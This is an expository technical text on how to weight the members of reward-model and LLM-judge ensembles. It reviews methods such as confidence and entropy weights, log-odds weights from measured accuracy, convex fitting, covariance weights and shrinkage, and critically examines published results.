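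Confidence weights make more sense for probabilities, which the sigmoid has squashed, or for votes, which don't record how strongly a member prefers a response. Take three members with probabilities of 0.95, 0.30 and 0.20. Their average is 0.48, so the ensemble picks the second response. Jiménez's weights raise the result to 0.52, so the ensemble picks the first. Adding the log-odds gives 0.67. If the members meet the conditions above, 0.67 is the correct probability, and the confidence-weighted result is closer to it than the plain average is.

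Multiplying a member's scores by ten makes it far more confident but no more accurate, so differences in scale make confidence a poor guide to correctness. Rescaling by the root mean square removes these differences, but it also makes all the members about equally confident on average, including the less accurate ones. Correcting for overconfidence requires labelled pairs. The usual method divides a member's margins by a constant, called a temperature, chosen to minimise the Bradley–Terry loss on those pairs. For C, the loss on the five example pairs keeps falling as the temperature rises, so calibration shrinks its margins towards zero and effectively removes it from the ensemble.

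Calibration on average isn't enough either. A member that is 70% sure of every answer and right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't show which of its answers are more likely to be right. *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026) tests confidence weighting by having a language model answer each question several times, attach a confidence to each answer, and take a vote. Weighting the votes by confidence raised accuracy by 1.5 points for the paper's own training method, RLCM, and by 0.4 points for GRPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, but lowered it by 0.8 points for a calibration method called RLCR. The RLCR model stated its confidence in only a few coarse steps, so the weights carried almost no information.

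### A case where confidence weights helped

*Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) weights the criteria of a rubric instead of separate judges. An LLM judge passes or fails a response on each criterion, such as "has an empathetic tone", and the usual score is the share of criteria passed. Each criterion is in effect a voting member, and some are much harder to judge than others.

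Their method, URW, asks the judge about each criterion six times, with six paraphrases of the same question. The majority answer becomes the verdict. The fraction of paraphrases that dissent from the verdict, d, measures the judge's uncertainty. To turn d into a weight, Pan and colleagues use about 2,000 labelled judgements. For each of these, they calculate the distance s between the share of "pass" answers and the correct label, which is 0 or 1. The weight of a new verdict is then

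w = (1 + number of labelled judgements with s ≥ d) / (number of labelled judgements + 1).

With six paraphrases, d can only be 0, 1/6, 1/3 or 1/2, so there are only four possible weights before URW scales them to sum to one. A unanimous verdict always gets a weight of 1. If the judge was unanimous and right on 70% of the labelled judgements, a single dissenting answer cuts the weight to 0.3. A very reliable judge therefore loses a lot of weight on a criterion when even one paraphrase changes its answer.

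Pan and colleagues prove that if new judgements resemble the labelled ones, the probability that a verdict is correct and has a weight of 0.1 or less is at most 10%. The same holds for any other threshold, so for a weight of 0.2 or less the limit is 20%. The proof doesn't limit how often a wrong verdict gets a high weight. A judge that gives the same wrong answer to all six paraphrases still gets full weight.

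They report that URW consistently improves accuracy on preference benchmarks. The simpler confidence weights they ran as baselines mostly helped too. The table shows two of these, with DeepSeek V4 Pro as the judge. One treats the answers to the paraphrases as draws from a binomial distribution and derives the weight from a Bayesian estimate. The other samples answers to the same question repeatedly at a high temperature and uses the share of votes as the weight.

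| Benchmark | Equal weights | Bayesian weights from paraphrases | Weights from repeated sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| RubricBench | 78.0% | 78.1% | 78.1% |
| ResearchQA | 63.3% | 63.9% | 66.9% |
| RM-Bench | 72.9% | 73.9% | 71.1% |
| RewardBench, Chat Hard | 76.6% | 77.2% | 78.5% |
| RewardBench 2, precise instructions | 62.5% | 68.8% | 73.1% |

Most of the gains are under three points. The exception is the RewardBench 2 domain on precise instructions, where the gains are 6.3 and 10.6 points. Repeated sampling lowers accuracy on RM-Bench.

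This setting is probably favourable for two reasons. All the verdicts come from one judge, so agreement in five answers out of six means roughly the same thing for every criterion, and members don't differ in scale. URW also uses labels to decide how much a given level of agreement should count. An ensemble of separately trained reward models has neither advantage.

### A case where they didn't help

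In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) tried entropy weights on an ensemble of six small language models. The models were trained on simple stories and tested on predicting the next word in Simple English Wikipedia. For each word, the ensemble averaged the models' probabilities, either equally or with weights based on the entropy of each model's prediction. Yunis also tried weights based on how far each model's prediction was from the ensemble's, and searched temperatures from 0.01 to 100 and several mixtures with equal weights.

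The loss (lower is better) was 7.68 with equal weights, 7.69 with entropy weights and 7.67 with disagreement weights. The margins of error were 0.02 to 0.03, so the three are indistinguishable. Yunis suggests that neither low entropy nor disagreement shows whether an unusual prediction is right, and that such predictions are right about as often as they are wrong.

The result is weaker evidence against confidence weighting than it looks. The formula in the thesis takes a softmax of the entropy, not the negative entropy, so an unsure model gets more weight than a confident one. If the code matches the formula, Yunis tested the reverse of the usual rule. The models were also far outside their training data. A loss of 7.68 corresponds to giving the right word a probability of about 1 in 2,200, and there is little reason to expect any model's confidence to be informative at that level.

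### RaRE: confidence-weighted judges in training

*Judging the Judges* proposes RaRE, a method that uses two LLM judges to train a language model. Each judge reads a prompt, a response and a rubric, and rates the response from 1 to 5. Instead of taking only the number the judge writes, RaRE reads the probability that the judge assigned to each of the five digits. From these it calculates the expected rating E and the variance V. The judge's confidence is c = 1/(1 + V), and the reward is the confidence-weighted average of the expected ratings, divided by 5:

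reward = (1/5) · (c₁E₁ + c₂E₂) / (c₁ + c₂).

These weights usually stay close to equal. Suppose one judge puts all its probability on a 5 and the other splits its probability evenly between 2 and 3. Their confidences are 1 and 0.8, so the weighted average is 3.89, while the plain average is 3.75. A judge's weight drops much only when its probability is split between distant ratings. For example, an even split between 1 and 5 gives a confidence of 0.2.

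RaRE also discards responses on which the judges disagree strongly. The training algorithm, GRPO, has the model write several responses to each prompt and pushes it towards those that score above the group's average. When the two ratings of a response differ by more than a threshold, such as 1.2 points, RaRE replaces its reward with the average reward of the remaining responses, so the response has no effect on training.

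The experiments trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with four billion parameters, and scored it on HealthBench, a set of health conversations with grading criteria. Before this training, it scored 0.257.

| Reward used in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 0.339 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 alone | 0.338 |
| GPT-4o-mini alone, discarding disagreements between the two | 0.342 |
| Both, averaging the written ratings, discarding disagreements | 0.295 |
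| Both, confidence-weighted, keeping every response | 0.330 |
| Both, confidence-weighted, discarding disagreements | 0.364 |

Without the filter, confidence weighting does slightly worse than either judge alone. With the filter, it beats the average of the written ratings by 6.9 points, and *Judging the Judges* credits confidence weighting with a large gain. But that comparison also replaces whole-number ratings with expected ratings, which are much finer. Lail and Markham's results suggest that finer ratings help in themselves, since they break ties. RaRE's whole-number ratings normally use a ten-point scale, so the scale may have changed as well. *Judging the Judges* doesn't report an equal-weight average of the same expected ratings, which would show what the weighting adds.

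The paper compares different measures of confidence on 1,000 HealthBench prompts. Weighting by the probability of the most likely rating scored 0.214, against 0.336 for RaRE's formula and 0.266 for the untrained model. That measure treats a judge split between 4 and 5 the same as one split between 1 and 5, which may explain some of the drop. Random variation between training runs may also explain some of it. In another test on these prompts, with a different pair of judges, thresholds that discarded 9%, 5% and 2% of responses gave scores of 0.301, 0.330 and 0.273. Such small changes in the data are unlikely to have such large and uneven effects. The published intervals for HealthBench come from resampling the test prompts, so they leave out differences between training runs.

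On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, RaRE scored 0.412 and the best single judge scored 0.406, averaged over five training runs. The difference is not statistically significant.

In one example from the training logs, weighting by confidence could not correct a lenient judge. The rubric required the response to state that doctors shouldn't override a child's refusal to donate bone marrow, but the response argued the opposite. GPT-4o-mini's expected rating was 4.99, and a newer DeepSeek judge's was 1.96. An expected rating of 4.99 leaves almost no room for variance on this scale, so GPT-4o-mini's confidence was at least 0.96, while the DeepSeek judge's was at most 0.963. The weighted average was therefore no lower than the plain one, to within rounding, although GPT-4o-mini was plainly wrong. GPT-4o-mini also gave the higher rating in 99.6% of the cases where the two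 judges disagreed strongly.

### ENCORE: one fixed weight per member

*Multi-head Reward Aggregation Guided by Entropy* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced ENCORE, the main example of fixed entropy weighting for reward models. ENCORE combines heads that each score a response on one safety criterion, such as respecting privacy or avoiding toxic language.

The builder first has a strong language model, Llama3-70B-Instruct, rate the responses in about 70,000 preference pairs from 0 to 1 on each of ten criteria. A smaller model with ten heads then learns to reproduce the ratings. For each criterion k, the builder calculates the entropy of the ratings in the training data,

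H_k = −Σ q_k(r) · log q_k(r),

where q_k(r) is the share of responses with rating r and the sum runs over all the ratings. The weight of head k is

w_k = exp(−H_k/τ) / [exp(−H₁/τ) + … + exp(−H₁₀/τ)],

where the temperature τ is 2 by default. A very high temperature makes the weights equal, and a very low one puts almost all the weight on the criterion with the lowest entropy. None of this uses preference labels.

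At τ = 2 the weights differ only moderately. If the ratings come in steps of 0.1, there are 11 possible values and the entropy can't exceed log 11, or about 2.4. The largest possible weight is then only exp(2.4/2), or about 3.3, times the smallest.

Li and colleagues chose this rule because criteria with higher entropy tended to be less accurate. They measured accuracy as how often a criterion's rating was higher for the response that people preferred. The correlation between entropy and accuracy was −0.96 on one safety dataset, −0.93 on their two datasets combined, and −0.89 with 20 criteria and a smaller rating model. These correlations are strong, but each is based on 10 or 20 criteria, all about safety and all rated by Llama models.

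They also offer a theoretical argument. Suppose a builder fits the weights by gradient descent on the Bradley–Terry loss. The gradient for weight k is

Σ D_i · [φ_k(A_i) − φ_k(B_i)],

where φ_k(A_i) and φ_k(B_i) are head k's scores for the two responses in pair i, and D_i, which lies between −1 and 1, is the slope of the loss for that pair. If head k's margins are random with respect to the labels, the positive and negative terms tend to cancel. A weight that starts near zero then stays near zero, so training would ignore the head, just as ENCORE nearly does.

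The argument is sound for a head that guesses at random. The weak step is the proof's assumption that high entropy amounts to random guessing. Entropy measures how a head's ratings are spread and doesn't measure whether they match people's preferences. A head that used all 11 ratings equally often and always rated the preferred response higher would have maximum entropy and perfect accuracy. The published version, *ENCORE* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), adds that the effect extends to any head with a large noisy component, which is true but doesn't connect noise to entropy. The case for the rule is therefore the measured correlation, and a builder with other kinds of members would need to check that it holds for them.

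On the five safety test sets in RewardBench, with the same ten heads and different weights, the results were as follows.

| Weights | Do Not Answer | Harmless requests that sound harmful | All five sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| One criterion chosen at random | 66.4% | 53.6% | 76.4% |
| Random | 81.6% | 65.3% | 84.2% |
| Uniform | 79.4% | 70.4% | 85.5% |
| From a trained gating network | 77.2% | 73.6% | 86.0% |
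| Equal, on the five lowest-entropy criteria | 90.4% | 68.8% | 87.3% |
| ENCORE | 91.9% | 72.4% | 88.5% |

ENCORE beats uniform weights by 3.0 points and random weights by 4.3. The gain over uniform weights is about 22 of the 740 prompts, and about 17 of those are in Do Not Answer, a set of 136 requests that a model should refuse. ENCORE and uniform weights are tied on the three sets missing from the table, where both score 98% or more. Averaging five criteria chosen at random also does well on Do Not Answer, at 87.5%. A few of the ten criteria therefore probably lower the score on these prompts, and many ways of reducing their influence would help.

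In a second experiment, which started from a different reward model, ENCORE scored 83.1%, random weights 80.6% and uniform weights 77.7%. Random weights were therefore almost three points better than uniform ones. ENCORE's score is doubtful because its results on the five individual sets are identical to those of the five lowest-entropy criteria in the table above, which average 87.3%. At least one of the entries must be a mistake. An entropy rule scored poorly when Lee and colleagues compared several rules on one set of heads. That comparison is covered later, together with BaseReward's weighting by average margin.

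Applying ENCORE's formula to ordinary reward models raises a problem of scale, since their scores have no fixed range. Multiplying a member's scores by a factor a raises the entropy of their distribution by log a, which divides the member's weight by a^(1/τ). At τ = 1 the lower weight cancels the change of scale. At τ = 2 it cancels only part of the change, so a member with scores 100 times as large still has 10 times the influence. If each member's scores in the running example follow a bell curve with a spread proportional to its typical margin, the ensemble gets two pairs right at τ = 2, because C still dominates. It gets four right at τ = 1, where the rule is the same as averaging rescaled margins.

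Low entropy can also mean that a member gives nearly every response the same rating. Li and colleagues consider this unlikely with a capable rating model, and add that constant ratings might reflect justified confidence that every response meets the criterion. ENCORE gives a perfectly constant member the highest weight, but this doesn't affect the ranking because the member's margin between any two responses is always zero.

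A nearly constant member can lower the ensemble's accuracy. For example, a member might rate 95% of responses 1 and the other 5%, chosen at random, 0. Its entropy is 0.2, so at τ = 2 its weight before scaling is 0.90. A perfectly accurate member that uses all 11 ratings equally often gets 0.30. On the 9.5% of pairs where the nearly constant member rates the two responses differently, its weighted margin of 0.90 is larger than any the accurate member can produce, so the ensemble's choice is random. The ensemble is right on about 95% of pairs, while the accurate member alone would be right on all of them.

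## Fitting weights on labelled pairs

Entropy weighting works poorly when a reward model's entropy has little to do with its accuracy. Labelled pairs can be used to measure how often each model picks the response people prefer. A builder can use this accuracy to weight each model separately, or search for the combination of weights that works best.

### Weights from measured accuracy

Suppose member k ranks a share p_k of pairs correctly, the members err independently, and neither response is favoured beforehand. A vote for the first response comes with probability p_k if people really prefer that response and with probability 1 − p_k if they don't. By Bayes' rule, the vote multiplies the odds in favour of the first response by p_k/(1 − p_k), and a vote for the second response divides the odds by the same number. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, so each vote counts with the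 weight

w_k = log(p_k / (1 − p_k)),

and the first response wins if the weighted votes for it outweigh those against. This rule always picks the response that is more probable given the votes, so under these assumptions no other way of counting the same votes can be right more often.

For members with accuracies of 90%, 60% and 60%, the log-odds weights are 2.20, 0.41 and 0.41. The two weak members have a combined weight of 0.81, so they can never outvote the strong one. The ensemble therefore always follows the strong member and is right on 90% of pairs, compared with 79.2% for a plain majority vote. Weights proportional to accuracy would not improve on the majority vote, because 0.6 + 0.6 is more than 0.9 and the two weak members would still win whenever they agreed. Under log-odds weights, it takes six agreeing members at 60% to overrule one at 90%.

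In the running example, the weights are 1.39 for A, 0.41 for B and −0.41 for C. C is right on only 40% of pairs, so the rule counts each of its votes as a vote for the other response. A still decides every pair, and the ensemble gets four of five right.

Accuracies measured on a few pairs are rough. A member that happens to rank all five of its labelled pairs correctly would get an infinite weight. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Yanran Li, 2026) avoids this with a flat prior over each member's accuracy, which amounts to adding one right answer and one wrong answer to its record. Five out of five then gives a weight of log(6/1), or 1.79. A member whose true accuracy is 70% should have a weight of 0.85, but an estimate from 20 labelled pairs has a standard error of about 0.5.

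Li compared weighted votes on two benchmarks, JudgeBench and RewardBench, using half of the pairs to measure the judges and the other half to test the voting rules. JudgeBench has 350 pairs with objectively correct answers. Most of the judges on RewardBench are reward models.

| Rule | JudgeBench, 38 judges | RewardBench, 104 judges |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 70.4% | 90.2% |
| Weights proportional to accuracy | 70.7% | 91.0% |
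| Log-odds weights | 73.9% | 93.6% |
| Log-odds weights, three most accurate judges only | 80.3% | 95.7% |

Log-odds weights gain about 3.5 points over a majority vote on both benchmarks. Keeping only three judges gains more, which could not happen if the judges erred independently and the weights were right. Many of the judges belong to the same model families and share mistakes, but log-odds weighting counts each judge's vote as independent evidence. Six copies of one member at 60% have a combined weight of 2.43, so they would always overrule a member at 90%, and the ensemble's accuracy would drop to 60%. The full panel's probabilities also suggest that shared evidence is overcounted. Their average log loss on JudgeBench is 1.23, worse than the 0.69 from assigning 50% to every pair, so the panel is often very confident and wrong.

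Li still recommends keeping every judge and then correcting the ensemble's probabilities with a three-parameter curve fitted on labelled pairs. After this correction, the full panel has a lower log loss than the best five judges on all four benchmarks. The advantage is largest when labels are scarce. On RewardBench, the full panel reaches a loss of 0.01 with 75 labels, while the best five judges need more than 300 to do the same.

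These corrected losses are too low to be believable. Each pair on which the final probability favours the wrong response adds at least log 2, or 0.69, to the total loss. The full panel's average loss of 0.016 on JudgeBench would therefore require errors on at most 2.3% of pairs, but the same votes pick the wrong response on 26%. The correction only maps one number to another, so it can't add information about which response is better. The right answer probably has the same code in nearly every pair, and the curve learns to predict that code whatever the judges vote. A corrected majority vote also scores between 0.020 and 0.023 on JudgeBench, RewardBench and RewardBench 2, although the three differ widely in difficulty. The raw accuracies in the table don't use this curve and look sound, but the finding about 75 labels should carry little weight.

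Better weights can't remove mistakes that all the members share. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, 2026) proves a lower limit on the error rate when members are equally accurate and equally correlated. If each member is right 80% of the time and the hidden scores behind their errors have a correlation of 0.5, even the best rule is wrong on at least 11.7% of cases, however many members it combines.

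### Estimating accuracy without labels

If members err independently, the builder can work out their accuracies from how often they agree. Let s_k = 2p_k − 1, which is 0 for a member that guesses and 1 for a perfect one. Members 1 and 2 agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability (1 + s₁s₂)/2. Their agreement rate therefore reveals the product s₁s₂. With three members there are three such products, and

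s₁² = (s₁s₂) · (s₁s₃) / (s₂s₃).

With members at 90%, 60% and 60%, the strong one agrees with each weak one on 58% of pairs, and the weak ones agree with each other on 52%. The products are 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04, so s₁² is 0.16 × 0.16 / 0.04 = 0.64, s₁ is 0.8, and the first member's accuracy comes out at 90% without using any labels. But members at 10%, 40% and 40% would agree exactly as often, so with two options the builder has to assume that the members are mostly better than chance.

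Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues (2026), in *A Jury, Not an Electorate*, apply this idea to language models that answer questions. They prove that agreement is enough to determine every model's accuracy if there are at least three options and at least three of the models do something other than guess, even if no model is better than chance. They find the accuracies by expectation maximisation, which starts from an initial estimate of each model's accuracy and alternates two steps. The first step uses the accuracies to calculate how likely each answer is to be right. The second sets each model's accuracy to the average probability of the answers it gave. They repeat the steps until the accuracies stop changing, then convert the accuracies to log-odds weights.

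The test used nine small language models, each with at most three billion parameters, and 1,560 questions, mostly multiple-choice. It used half of the questions to fit the weights.

| What each model supplies | Equal weights | Weights from labels | Weights from agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 63.0% | 73.0% | 72.3% |
| How often it gives each answer in eight samples | 71.4% | 76.2% | 76.9% |

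The best single model scored 75.0%. Weights from agreement did about as well as weights from 780 labelled questions. The 0.6-point lead in the lower row could be chance, because its interval runs from −0.6 to +2.0 when Rozza and colleagues allow for refitting. The method beat equal weights in all the pools of seven models but in only 79% of the pools of three. About four fifths of the gain over the best single model came from one set of school mathematics problems, on which that model was weak.

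Rozza and colleagues also found that their models agreed on wrong answers more often than independent models would. As a result, the combined probabilities were far too high, averaging 99.1% when 76.9% of the answers were right. Shared mistakes are the main danger for a reward-model ensemble. If most members overrate long responses, they will agree with one another, and the method will give the lowest weights to the members that don't share the bias.

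Two results on preference pairs suggest that the benefit varies. Li also ran an estimator of this kind, which scored 92.7% on RewardBench, compared with 90.2% for the majority vote and 93.6% for weights from labels. On JudgeBench it scored 70.9%, hardly above the majority vote. In *Time To Impeach LLM-as-a-Judge*, Huang, Vishwakarma and Sala (2025) had GPT-4o write 52 short programs that score responses on criteria such as readability and structure. Weighting the programs by agreement alone gave 82.2% accuracy, about five points above a majority vote of the same programs. With only three programs, accuracy was roughly 59%. Small programs that measure different things probably share fewer mistakes than language models do.

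### The convex program

Log-odds weights depend on each member's record alone. A joint fit looks at the combined margin instead. Let m_ik be member k's margin on labelled pair i, positive if the member agrees with the label, and let M_i = w₁m_i1 + … + w_K·m_iK be the ensemble's margin on that pair. The builder chooses the weights that minimise the average loss over N labelled pairs,

(1/N) · [ℓ(M₁) + … + ℓ(M_N)],

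subject to w_k ≥ 0 for every member and w₁ + … + w_K = 1. The usual choices for ℓ are the logistic loss log(1 + exp(−M)), which is the Bradley–Terry loss from reward-model training, and the squared loss (1 − M)², which asks for a margin of exactly 1 on every pair.

Both losses are convex, meaning that a straight line between two points on the curve never runs below it. M_i is a weighted sum of known numbers, so the loss is also convex as a function of the weights, and so is the average over pairs. The allowed weights form a convex set, because a blend of two valid sets of weights is also valid. For three members this set is a triangle, with one member at each corner. If a better point exists anywhere in the allowed set, convexity implies that the loss falls from the first step along the straight line towards it. Every local minimum is therefore a global one, and a standard solver finds it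 from any starting point.

The share of pairs the ensemble gets wrong, called the 0–1 error, doesn't have this property. It stays constant as the weights change until some M_i crosses zero, then jumps.

| Weights on A, B, C | Pairs right | Average logistic loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 4 of 5 | 0.505 |
| 0.75, 0.25, 0 | 4 of 5 | 0.527 |
| 0.55, 0.45, 0 | 5 of 5 | 0.550 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 3 of 5 | 0.638 |
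| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 2 of 5 | 0.740 |

If a solver minimizing the 0–1 error starts with all the weight on A, the error stays the same until B's weight reaches a third. The solver would therefore stop with four of the five pairs correct, although all five are possible. Logistic loss avoids this problem, but it is lowest with all the weight on A, which also gets four pairs correct.

The logistic loss is lowest with all the weight on A because it keeps falling as a margin grows, even when the pair is already ranked correctly. Weights of 0.55 on A and 0.45 on B raise the margin on pair 5 from −0.20 to +0.07, which lowers the loss a little. They also cut the margins on pairs 2 and 4 from 0.6 and 0.7 to 0.15 and 0.25, which raises it by more. The squared loss gives almost the same weights, 0.97 on A and 0.03 on B.

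When margins are small, fitting often puts all the weight on one member. Near zero, log(1 + exp(−M)) is almost a straight line, 0.69 − M/2, so minimising it is nearly the same as maximising the average margin. A blend's average margin is the weighted average of its members' average margins, which are 0.46 for A, 0.16 for B and −0.50 for C. It can't exceed the largest of these, so the minimum lies at the corner of the triangle where A has all the weight.

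The scale of the margins also affects the fitted weights. If the builder multiplies every margin by ten before fitting, margins on the wrong side of zero are penalized much more heavily, and the logistic loss is lowest with weights of about 0.57 on A and 0.43 on B. That ensemble gets all five pairs right. The multiplier is in effect one more parameter to fit, and fitting it with few labels is risky because the loss keeps falling as the multiplier grows whenever some weighting gets every labelled pair right. The five pairs are also only weak evidence for preferring the ensemble to A, since the two differ on just one pair.

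If negative weights were allowed, a joint fit could reverse C's votes, as the log-odds weights did. Requiring non-negative weights means that a bad member's weight can fall no lower than zero, which is a reasonable precaution when its poor record on a handful of pairs may be bad luck.

### GEM

The Generalized Ensemble Method, or GEM, is the version of this program that Michael Perrone and Leon Cooper proposed for neural networks in 1992. Shahhosseini, Hu and Pham (2019), in *Optimizing Ensemble Weights and Hyperparameters of Machine Learning Models for Regression Problems*, set it up for members that predict a number, such as a price, and minimise

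(1/n) · Σ (y_i − w₁·ŷ_i1 − … − w_K·ŷ_iK)²,

where y_i is the true value and ŷ_ik is member k's prediction. The weights are again non-negative and sum to one.

The predictions have to come from data the members have not trained on, because a member that had memorised its training data would look perfect and get all the weight. Shahhosseini and colleagues therefore split the data into several parts, train each member on all parts but one, and record its predictions for the part left out. They repeat this until every example has a prediction from a model not trained on it, then fit the weights on these predictions. Someone combining finished reward models can skip the retraining as long as the labelled pairs are new to all of them.

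They also argue that the search should include the members' settings, since the members that are best individually may not make the best ensemble. Their extended method tries different settings for each member and keeps the combination with the lowest ensemble error. Finished reward models have fixed settings, so only the weights can be fitted. Lee and colleagues tried GEM on their reward-model heads, and the results are in the comparison of rules below.

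### Covariance weights

With squared error the best weights have an explicit formula. Because the weights sum to one, the ensemble's error is the weighted sum of the members' errors. If the members are unbiased and C is the matrix of variances and covariances of their errors, the ensemble's error variance is wᵀCw. The weights that minimise it are

w = C⁻¹1 / (1ᵀC⁻¹1),

where 1 stands for a column of ones. Each member's weight is the sum of its row in C⁻¹, rescaled so that the weights add up to one. J. M. Bates and Clive Granger derived the formula for two forecasts in 1969, and Clemen and Winkler (1986) give it for any number, with C estimated from past errors.

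If two members have uncorrelated errors with variances of 1 and 4, C⁻¹1 is (1, 0.25), which normalizes to weights of 0.8 and 0.2. The weighted ensemble's error variance is 0.8, compared with 1 for the better member alone and 1.25 for the plain average.

If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, their covariance is 0.5 × 1 × 2 = 1. The inverse of C is then

(1/3) × [4, −1; −1, 1],

whose rows sum to 1 and 0. The better member gets all the weight. The weaker member's error now consists of the better member's error plus unrelated noise, so it has nothing to add.

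At a correlation of 0.8 the weights become 1.33 and −0.33. Subtracting a little of the weaker member cancels part of the error they share, and the variance falls back to 0.8. Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues show in *The forecast combination puzzle* that, with two members, both weights lie between 0 and 1 only if the correlation is below the ratio of the smaller standard deviation to the larger, here 1/2. GEM doesn't allow negative weights, so its weights stay at 1 and 0 for every correlation of 0.5 or more. Reward models that started from the same pretrained network often share much of their error, so a joint fit may well give many of them a weight of exactly zero.

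Preference labels record only which response is better, not by how much, so the builder has to invent a target margin, such as 1, to measure error with this formula. A member whose margins are typically 20 will then appear to make very large errors even if it ranks every pair correctly. Rescaling the margins first reduces this problem.

### The forecast combination puzzle

The formula gives the best weights if the builder knows C. In practice the builder estimates C from data, and the estimated weights often do worse than equal ones. Economists, who have combined forecasts since the 1960s, call this the forecast combination puzzle.

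Bates and Granger tried combining two models' monthly forecasts of airline passenger miles for 1953, an example that *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) reproduces. After twenty years of further studies, Clemen (1989) asked in *Combining forecasts* why the simple average is so robust. Stock and Watson (2004), in *Combination Forecasts of Output Growth in a Seven-Country Data Set*, then tested many schemes on quarterly data from 1959 to 1999, with up to 73 predictors for each country. Forecasts from single predictors were unstable, and the simple mean was among the most successful ways of combining them. Stock and Watson named this the "forecast combination puzzle". The review *Forecast combinations* (2022) reports that newer studies keep finding the same pattern.

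Smith and Wallis (2009), in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, blame the error in estimating the weights from a limited sample. Claeskens and colleagues put this into a formula. If two unbiased forecasts have errors e₁ and e₂, and the estimated weight w is independent of them, the combined forecast's variance equals the variance at the average value of w plus

var(w) × var(e₁ − e₂).

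Equal weights don't add this variance term, because they are fixed. Estimating the weights is worthwhile only if the gain from better weights is larger than the variance it adds.

Estimating covariance weights from N examples adds roughly (K − 1)/N times the lowest achievable variance, where K is the number of members. Suppose two members have uncorrelated errors with variances of 1 and 1.5. The best weights are 0.6 and 0.4, which give a variance of 0.600, while equal weights give 0.625. Estimating the weights adds about 0.6/N, so the builder needs about 24 labelled examples to match the plain average. With variances of 1 and 4, two or three examples are enough.

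The penalty grows with the number of members. Lee and colleagues' network has 100 heads, so fitting it on 40 labelled pairs would mean estimating 99 free weights from 40 numbers, and the estimated covariance matrix would have no inverse. Requiring non-negative weights makes the problem solvable again, but it doesn't add information to the labels.

Claeskens and colleagues simulated two forecasts of the same artificial time series. They estimated the weights from 30 observations and repeated the experiment a million times for each setting. In the table, "inverse variance" means that each forecast's weight is proportional to 1 divided by its error variance, ignoring the covariance between the two forecasts' errors.

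| Error variance of each forecast alone | Equal weights | Inverse variance | Covariance weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.19 and 1.19 | 1.03 | 1.03 | 1.07 |
| 2.78 and 1.69 | 1.77 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| 5.26 and 2.32 | 2.71 | 2.32 | 2.28 |

Covariance weights are 3.5% worse than the average when the forecasts are equally good, but estimated weights beat the average by up to 16% when one forecast is much better. In the last row, the better forecast alone has a variance of 2.32, so nearly all of the gain comes from ignoring the weaker one.

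Inverse-variance weights perform well in all three rows. Smith and Wallis recommend them over the full formula because they require only one number per member, while the full formula also needs a covariance for every pair. In the example with variances of 1 and 4 and a correlation of 0.5, the inverse-variance weights stay at 0.8 and 0.2 and give a variance of 1.12, compared with the ideal 1.00 and the average's 1.75. Log-odds weights have the same advantage, since the builder estimates each member's accuracy separately.

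Elliott (2011), in *Averaging and the Optimal Combination of Forecasts*, examines how much optimal weights can improve on equal weights. Equal weights are optimal whenever every row of C has the same sum, as when all members are equally accurate and equally correlated. The gain is tiny when C is close to meeting this condition. In professional forecasts of US economic growth, he found that the forecasters' errors had similar variances and were strongly correlated, because the same unexpected events affected all of them. He then formed 9,015 groups of three forecasters, fitted covariance weights on the first two thirds of each group's record, and tested them on the rest. Fitted weights can't do worse than averaging on the data used to fit them, but on the later data averaging did better in more than half of the groups.

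Reward models that differ only in their random seed resemble Elliott's forecasters. They have similar accuracies and shared errors, so fitting weights gains little. Models from different sources, such as the judges in the FLIP experiment or member C in the running example, can differ in accuracy by far more than the error in estimating it from a few dozen labels. The puzzle is a poor argument for equal weights in those cases.

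*On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) gives another explanation, which is that the process behind the data may change, so that weights fitted on past data are out of date. The same could happen with reward models if the weights are fitted on labelled pairs from one task and used on another. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) argues that the usual tests of forecast accuracy have little power to distinguish two weightings of the same members, because random variation in the members can hide quite large differences between weightings. Some reported ties between averaging and fitted weights may therefore conceal a real advantage for one or the other.

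### Shrinking towards equal weights

A builder doesn't have to choose between fitted and equal weights. Shrinkage mixes them:

w = λ · (equal weights) + (1 − λ) · (fitted weights),

where λ lies between 0 and 1. *The use of prior information in forecast combination* (1990), by Diebold and Pauly, derives such a mixture from Bayesian statistics. Their method treats equal weights as the prior belief and lets the data pull the answer away from it. The least-squares fit and the simple average are its two extremes.

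*Bias–Variance Trade-Off and Shrinkage of Weights in Forecast Combination* calculates how much to shrink. Equal weights are wrong in the same way every time, which is a bias, and fitted weights are wrong in a different way for each sample, which is variance. Let G be the extra error of equal weights over the best weights, and V the average extra error of fitted weights. If the fitted weights are right on average, the mixture's extra error is

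λ²G + (1 − λ)²V,

which is smallest at λ = V/(V + G). The result is GV/(V + G), which is always below both G and V.

For the two members with variances of 1 and 1.5, G is 0.025. With ten labelled examples V is about 0.06, so λ should be 0.71. The mixture's variance is then 0.618, compared with 0.625 for equal weights and 0.660 for fitted ones. Shrinkage avoids the higher variance that comes from fitting on too little data, but its variance is only about 1% lower than the plain average's. The builder also has to estimate G and V, and errors in those estimates can easily cancel such a small gain.

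Adding a penalty of μ · Σ(w_k − 1/K)² to the average loss in the convex program also shrinks the weights towards equality. The problem stays convex because the penalty is convex. A larger μ shrinks the weights more. The builder can choose μ by fitting on some of the labelled pairs and testing on the others, but this leaves fewer pairs for fitting the weights.

How well shrinkage works depends on the equal-weight ensemble it shrinks towards. In the running example the fitted weights are 1, 0, 0. Shrinking them towards equal weights on the raw margins gives C some weight, and once λ passes 0.44 the ensemble gets pair 3 wrong as well as pair 5. If the builder first divides each member's margins by their root mean square, equal weights get four of the five pairs right, so shrinking towards them does little harm.

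The best amount of shrinkage falls as the number of labels grows. In the example with variances of 1 and 1.5, the best λ is 0.71 with 10 labelled examples, 0.19 with 100 and 0.02 with 1,000.

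## Updating weights from one to forty labelled pairs

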